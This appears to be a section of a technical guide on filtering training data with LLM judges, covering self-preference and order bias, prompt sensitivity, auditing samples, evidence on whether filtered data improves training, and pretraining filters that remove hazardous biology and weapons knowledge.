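Many datasets contain text written by models, sometimes by the same model that filters it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, so taste could not explain the results. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, the paper compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models.

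On code, eight of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient with their own work. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models, but such errors were rare, since 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges were also more lenient with themselves, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

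There are at least two possible mechanisms. A model that misunderstands a task when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging the code, as the explanation of leniency above would predict. Judges may also favour text that is familiar to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and found that answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from other judges. Judges of the same family also assigned each word or part of a word in these answers about twice the probability, on average, that other judges did. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61 percent, which suggests that familiarity is part of the cause but doesn't prove it.

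*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that leading models assigned to one another and, unlike some other studies, found no strong sign that they favoured models from their own family.

The bias lowers purity among the answers written by the judge's own family. Suppose half of all answers are bad and a judge accepts 95 percent of the good ones. If it also accepts 10 percent of the bad answers from unrelated models but 15 percent of those from its own family, purity is 90.5 percent for the unrelated models' answers and 86.4 percent for its family's. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias on the simple instructions without eliminating it. A precaution that takes less compute is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the data.

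### Sensitivity to the prompt's wording

A judge's verdict can depend on how the prompt asks for it, even when the criteria stay the same. Rao and Callison-Burch asked Decider for ratings both as a choice among labelled options and as a position on an ordered scale. The scale version was 8.8 points more accurate on one set of chatbot replies and 7.8 points less accurate on another. Soumik found that asking for step-by-step analysis raised Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points but made no significant difference for the other four judges.

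Criteria leave gaps, and a model may fill them differently depending on the wording around them. Google's guidance treats large swings between repeated scores as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. In a filter, the wording mainly affects which borderline items are kept. A team that rewords its prompt halfway through a corpus should rerun the first half with the new prompt, so that both halves are judged by the same standard.

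Running the same model with a second prompt doesn't provide an independent opinion. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, judges' errors were as strongly correlated when their prompts differed in style as when the style was the same.

### Order bias in pairwise filtering

Some filters compare two answers and keep the better one, usually to build training data about human preferences. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the answers reversed 55.4 percent of the verdicts, and 78.8 percent of those from judges in Google's Gemma 2 family. Independent random errors alone couldn't reverse more than half, so these judges must have been choosing by position. Norman and colleagues found that some judges with severe order bias also gave highly repeatable verdicts, so repeated runs in the same order would not reveal the bias.

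Soumik measured almost no order bias in newer models, but the answers being compared were identical and the judge could call a tie, which makes the right verdict easy to see. An earlier paper, also called *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges and found that order bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers.

Position bias can't arise when a judge sees one item at a time, but it can when a prompt contains several items or a list of candidates, as in merchant matching. For pairs, the usual remedy is to run both orders and keep only the verdicts that match. This removes verdicts that only follow position, but in Awuni and colleagues' study it would also have discarded more than half of the pairs, including some on which the judge had a real preference.

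### Auditing accepted and rejected items

Neither confidence nor agreement reveals mistakes that judges share, so experts have to check random samples of what the filter accepted and rejected, as well as the review queue. They should see the items in mixed order, without the judge's verdicts.

Each kind of label needs its own sample. A random 100 of the 1,633 merchant labels would contain about three errors, too few to show where the errors are concentrated. If experts checked 100 labels of each kind, they would probably find six or seven errors among the "no match" labels and at most one among the matches.

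Checking a random sample of rejected items can reveal good ones that the filter removed. The beekeepers' filter would reject 18,000 of their 50,000 pairs, including about 6,000 good ones, so a random sample of 100 rejected pairs should contain about 33 good ones. If most of those 33 come from one forum, the rules are probably too strict for the way people write there.

The same reasoning applies to any feature that might bias the judge, such as an item's length or the model that wrote it. A separate sample for every combination of features would soon require too many labels. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes a regression model that uses one set of scores to estimate how the gap between human and automatic graders varies with several features at once.

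A filter needs a new audit whenever its judge or its data changes. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so a team should use a fixed version where one exists. To compare an old judge with a new one, the team can run both on the same unlabelled items and have experts label a random sample of those where the verdicts differ. The other items don't affect the comparison, because both judges are right or both are wrong. Suppose the verdicts differ on 400 of 10,000 items, and experts agree with the new judge on 40 of the 100 they label. The new judge is right on about 160 and the old one on about 240, so switching would add about 80 errors. Running the old judge twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict changed on 11 of 82 items between two runs.

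New data requires newly labelled items. Google suggests watching the agreement between two models to notice when quality deteriorates. This takes little effort, but it misses any new failure that the models share. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in purity from 95 to 90 percent, a team needs about 430 expert labels before the change and another 430 after it. With only 100 labels each time, it would probably notice a fall from 95 to 80 percent.

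## How good is the filtered data, and does training on it help?

An audit of accepted items shows whether experts approve of what a filter keeps, but a team needs separate evidence to tell whether training on those items makes a model better.

### What audits have found

He et al. published no audit of the OpsLLM data. Huang et al. could report that 97 percent of their merchant labels were correct because experts had already labelled every query, whereas most teams have only a small labelled sample to check against.

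Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, generated items that test whether language models are logically consistent. One item checks that a model which treats a golden retriever as a dog also treats it as a mammal. An OpenAI model filtered five sets of these items to remove those with bad grammar, ambiguity, obscure subjects or factual errors. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, cleaned a set of test questions about technical manuals by having Llama 3.1 70B rate each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 10 and keeping only the pairs rated 10. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a filter for examples that teach AI agents which permissions to give their helpers.

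| Audit | Sample | Result | 95% interval | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues, lowest of five datasets | 25 accepted items | 88% good | 70–96% | Opinions from outside the team |
| Richardson and colleagues, highest of five datasets | 28 accepted items | 100% good | 88–100% | Opinions from outside the team |
| Bhushan and colleagues | 24 ill-formed pairs | 71% removed | 51–85% | Good pairs lost |
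| *From Procedures to Permissions* | 100 items | 91% agreement with a second model | 84–95% | Agreement with experts |

The last result says least about purity, because the two models (GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol) may share mistakes.

Richardson and colleagues estimate precision at 0.88 or more on every dataset. They sampled 50 items per dataset before filtering, so each estimate is based on only the 22 to 38 items that the filter accepted. But sampling before filtering also shows what the filter discarded. In the dataset with the golden retriever, both annotators approved 39 of the 50 items, but the filter accepted only 22 and discarded about half of the good ones. Across all five datasets, both annotators approved 178 of 250 items, and the published rates imply that the filter discarded between 50 and 55 of those, or about 30 percent. But filtering raised the share of items that both annotators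 approved from 71 percent to between 90 and 94 percent.

For the manuals, three experts examined 100 pairs and found 24 ill-formed, usually because the question or answer was vague or made no sense out of context. The filter removed about 17 of the 24. The paper doesn't report how many good pairs the filter removed, but the totals allow a rough estimate. The filter cut the two test sets from 2,694 pairs to 1,867. If the rates in the sample held throughout, about 540 of the 827 removed pairs were ill-formed and about 290 were good. The filter would then have raised the share of good pairs from about 72 to 88 percent and lost about 15 percent of the good pairs.

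### Training with and without a filter

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, directly tested a filter on customer support data from Airbnb. Their system searches for relevant help documents and drafts replies. Support staff mark which documents were relevant and which draft they prefer, and these annotations become training data. An LLM judge discards annotations that score poorly for following the prompt or that conflict with what the staff member told the customer.

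Zhao and colleagues trained the system on the same batches of annotations with and without filtering by this judge. The judge removed 14.3 percent of the examples for document search and 34.5 percent of those for writing replies. With filtering, Recall@75, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 75 results, rose from 67.0 to 70.8 percent. The overlap between the documents the model cited and those people cited rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Precision among the first eight results and the helpfulness of replies hardly changed, and the replies' correctness stayed at 0.880.

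The filtered set was smaller, so the gain can't come from having more data. It is less likely that training on fewer examples helped by itself, but a control that removed the same number of examples at random would have ruled this out. The unfiltered scores for recall, precision and citations match, to three decimal places, those the paper gives elsewhere for models trained on an older set of annotations. If the comparison reused those results, the filtered and unfiltered versions differed in more than the filter.

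### Better ratings without better results

In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested whether data that experts rate more highly is also more useful. Their pipeline turns recordings of Korean medical and finance conferences into question-and-answer pairs. One optional stage rewrites the transcript before the pairs are made, and another filters the finished pairs by rewording or dropping those a judge rejects. Six experts and four LLM judges rated samples from 1 to 5 without knowing which version of the data they came from. Six small open-weight models then answered questions with each version available to consult.

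| | Neither stage | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average rating | 3.36 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Judges' average rating | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.99 |
| Accuracy of models using the pairs | 76.7% | 78.5% | 70.6% | 74.8% |

The version that experts and judges liked best was not the most useful one. Rewriting the transcript lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. The filter raised it by 1.8 points, but this gain was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With both stages on, the 90 percent interval for the change was −4.0 to +0.1 points, which excludes the 4.5-point gain that Shin and Kim had set in advance as worthwhile.

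The filter left about two thirds of the pairs unchanged, and it altered a number or a technical term in fewer than one in a hundred of those it reworded. It mostly improved how the pairs read, which seems to have raised the ratings. The models used the pairs only as reference material and weren't trained on them, so training could give a different result. Shin and Kim argue that it is easier for a corpus to do well as reference material than as training data.

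In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of building training corpora, the filter that agreed best with human judgments of web pages did not produce the best training data. That filter, AskLLM, asks a language model whether a page is worth training on. Its AUROC against the human labels was about 0.82, compared with about 0.73 for several filters built on fastText, a fast classifier that looks mainly at which words occur. But models trained on the pages AskLLM chose scored about 28.5 percent on a set of benchmarks, while several of the fastText filters led to scores above 31 percent. The fastText filters that led to the highest and lowest scores also agreed with the human labels about equally well. The paper concludes that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful pages.

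Those labels recorded people's general sense of quality. Experts who check whether an answer is correct are judging something more definite, and training on a wrong answer seems more likely to harm a model than training on a dull web page.

Some strict quality filters have produced strong training corpora. *Gaperon* (2025), a project that built French and English models, compared four English corpora and found FineWeb-Edu to be one of the two best. The corpora also differ in their sources, so this result is better evidence for the corpus as a whole than for its filter. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used language models to select educational web pages in 35 languages and reports consistent gains in models with 2 billion parameters. Its human labels were for English pages, which the team then machine-translated, so it is uncertain how well the judging models agree with native readers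 of the other languages.

### Comparisons with random selection

Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 of the beekeepers' 50,000 pairs. The association can decide which dataset to use by comparing a model trained on those 10,000 with one trained on all 50,000. It can't conclude from this comparison that the filter picked better pairs than random selection would, because a model trained on a random 10,000 might have done just as well.

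In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1 to 75 percent of three question-answering datasets, choosing the items at random or by one of five measures of difficulty. With most methods, training on half of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, and random selection was often the best method. Without the random control, several of the difficulty measures would have seemed effective at finding the valuable half. Shin and Kim also cite a large replication by Xia and colleagues (2025), in which few selection methods beat random choice.

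Other studies did find an advantage over random selection. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on data selected by DeepSeek-V3 and on data selected at random. DeepSeek-V3's selections generally did better, though random ones sometimes matched them at medium sizes. A small classifier trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 itself. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared methods using 10,000 items each and the same training settings. Its own method, which measures how much a model's answers to the same instruction differ, beat the best alternative by about 1 to 3 percent. On one noisy collection, its 10,000 items beat the whole collection by 4.9 points with Llama 3 8B and 3.3 points with Qwen2.5 7B. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection on Alpaca, the dataset that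 the *AlpaGasus* filter cleaned. Random subsets of 1 to 15 percent always did worse than the full set, while the paper's own selections did better.

The conflicting results partly fit a pattern in which selection helps more when the raw data is noisy and when the selected share is small. Pandia and colleagues used established datasets that probably contained few errors to remove. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found the clearest advantage over random selection at small sizes, and Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, also found that gains shrink as the budget grows. One reason is that if a filter keeps 80 percent of a collection, a random selection of the same size will share about 80 percent of its items.

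These selection methods differ from a judge tuned on expert labels, and most select items for usefulness rather than correctness. Their results are a baseline for a filter to beat, but they don't measure how much the tuning helps.

Selecting by length is another useful control, because many judges favour longer answers. A judge that improves a dataset may only be selecting long answers, which a simple program could do with very little compute. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025) includes the 8,000 items with the longest instructions among its comparisons, along with 8,000 random items and a selection made with the *AlpaGasus* scoring method. A filter that judges answers should instead be compared with selection by answer length.

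### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter the text used for pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training, to keep the model from learning certain dangerous facts. A false alarm removes a harmless document, and a miss leaves a hazardous one in the data. Precision here describes the documents the classifier flags, not the ones that remain.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. It caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in labelled test data. Its precision was 58 percent on documents from an expert-curated collection, and 44 percent when the test also included web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. A second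 filter, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled and model-labelled documents, could review the flagged documents and restore harmless ones.

The next table shows the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology, where the aim is a low score, and on four general benchmarks. The completion test scores each possible answer separately, so a model can't compare the options. The last stage of training used a smaller, higher-quality selection of text.

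| Filter in pretraining | Filter in last stage | Hazardous: multiple choice | Hazardous: completion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Hazardous knowledge fell to about chance level on the completion test, but not on the multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25 percent. General ability did not clearly decline. The apparent gains of one or two points in the last two rows may be due to chance, since they come largely from one benchmark. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the drop in hazardous knowledge is not simply the result of training on less text.

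The term list alone removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the combined filter removed only 0.9 percent. If the classifier was mostly right, nearly nine tenths of what the list removed was harmless. Losing this text barely changed benchmark scores, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. The models with the classifier in the last stage also had higher overall scores on MMLU, which tests general biology and other knowledge, than the model with the list throughout (44.8 and 43.9 percent against 43.2).

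The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as models protected by other methods. But they could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet itself, prompted with written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94, and only the smaller model needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

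Chen, Tucker and colleagues then had the small model scan everything and used the prompted Sonnet as a second step. This combination worked less well than the small model alone, and even slightly raised the hazardous-question score of the model trained on the filtered data. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that prompting may capture a subtle definition of harm less well than training on examples.

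With the small model alone, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the fall removed a third of the model's advantage over chance ((33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25)). None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant loss. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, because the team drew the filtered one from a larger pool. The team picked this threshold from several it tried, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

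Nobody has established how accurate a safety filter has to be. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge, notes that it did not systematically vary its classifier's quality. Removing less text at a time can reduce the amount of useful text lost to false alarms. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this had the same effect on medical ability as cutting the training compute by a factor of about 7,000, and the effect grew with model size.

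Filtering seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text without having learned anything specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, models still produced some unsafe images after training on a collection that the filter rated entirely safe, and further training on only safe images made them produce more unsafe images. However, the classifier used to label the images may have missed some unsafe ones, so a collection rated "0%" unsafe may still contain them.

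### Why pure data can make a poor training set

A filter that keeps only confident acceptances tends to keep easy items. If the model being trained can already answer them, it learns little from more of them, even if they are correct. Experiments by Pandia and colleagues showed that selecting for difficulty doesn't solve the problem either. They attribute this to poor coverage, because the selected items come from too few parts of the dataset.

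To measure coverage, they used a model's internal representations to sort the items into clusters of similar ones. Let *P*(*j*) be the share of the full dataset in cluster *j*, *Q*(*j*) the share of the selected items in it, and *M*(*j*) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σⱼ *P*(*j*) ln[*P*(*j*)/*M*(*j*)] + ½ Σⱼ *Q*(*j*) ln[*Q*(*j*)/*M*(*j*)].

The divergence is 0 if the selection has the same mix as the full dataset, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two have no clusters in common. If 50 percent of the beekeepers' pairs are about managing hives, 30 percent about disease and 20 percent about equipment, and filtering changes the shares to 60, 10 and 30 percent, the divergence is 0.033. For a random sample of 1,000 pairs, it would usually be below 0.001.

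Across the models and datasets Pandia and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so selections with worse coverage tended to produce less accurate models. Random selection always had the best coverage among the methods they compared. They then tried dividing the data into one cluster for each item they wanted to select, and took one item from each cluster. This did about as well as random selection on single datasets, and better than every other method on Tülu 3, a varied mixture of training data.

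Zero divergence is the wrong target for a filter, because bad items may be more common in some clusters. If most of the answers about disease recommend banned treatments, a good filter will remove most of them. The beekeepers should therefore compare the mix of topics in the filtered data with the mix in the pairs the experts approved.

Filters can also remove small groups of items without lowering purity, as in the web corpora with little African American Language. *AboutMe* (2024) notes that a mismatch between what a filter keeps and what the model is for can hurt performance on some tasks. If the beekeepers' filter removed every pair about an uncommon kind of hive, average benchmark scores might not change, but the model would be less useful to people who keep those hives.

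The remaining errors also matter more if they are consistent. Suppose the filtered set has 100 pairs on each of 100 topics, and 3 percent of the pairs are wrong. If the errors are scattered, each topic has about three wrong answers, and the model will probably learn the right answer. If the judge consistently misgrades answers on three topics, all 300 errors may be in those topics, and every training answer on them would be wrong. Purity is 97 percent in both cases. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so the second case is a real risk.

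### How to make a fair comparison

To find out whether its filter improves a model, the beekeepers' association would train the same starting model on several datasets:

- the pairs that the tuned filter accepted
- an equally large random sample of the raw pairs
- an equally large sample with the same distribution of answer lengths as the filtered pairs, chosen otherwise at random
- the pairs that the judge accepts under its first, untuned rules, cut to the same size
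- all the raw pairs

It would also test the starting model without extra training, a baseline that Nayak and colleagues say studies often omit. Comparing the first dataset with the fourth is the only way to see what the expert labels added. The first four datasets should have about the same number of items and tokens, since longer answers give a model more text to learn from. The number of training steps should also be the same.

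One training run per dataset is rarely enough, because results vary with the random sample and the order of training. If scores from repeated runs on the same kind of data have a standard deviation of one point, it would take about 17 runs on each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5 percent significance level. Six runs on each would be enough for a difference of two points. Each run of the random control should use a new sample.

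The test set must not be filtered. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that a classifier's accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.1 percent when three judges had to approve each item instead of one, which cut the number of items from 16,147 to 6,438. The paper describes measuring accuracy on the items that remained. If the test items were filtered too, some or all of the gain may have come from an easier test.

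The beekeepers should instead take their test questions at random from the unfiltered collection and keep them out of every training set. Many of the original answers will be wrong, so experts have to write or correct them. Dropping the questions with bad answers would bring back the same problem, because difficult questions probably attract more wrong answers. The experts, or a judge they have checked separately, should then grade the models' replies without knowing which dataset each model trained on. If the same judge filters the training data and grades the replies, the filtered model can score higher just by learning that judge's preferences. Reporting scores by topic would show whether an average gain hides a loss on something the filter removed.
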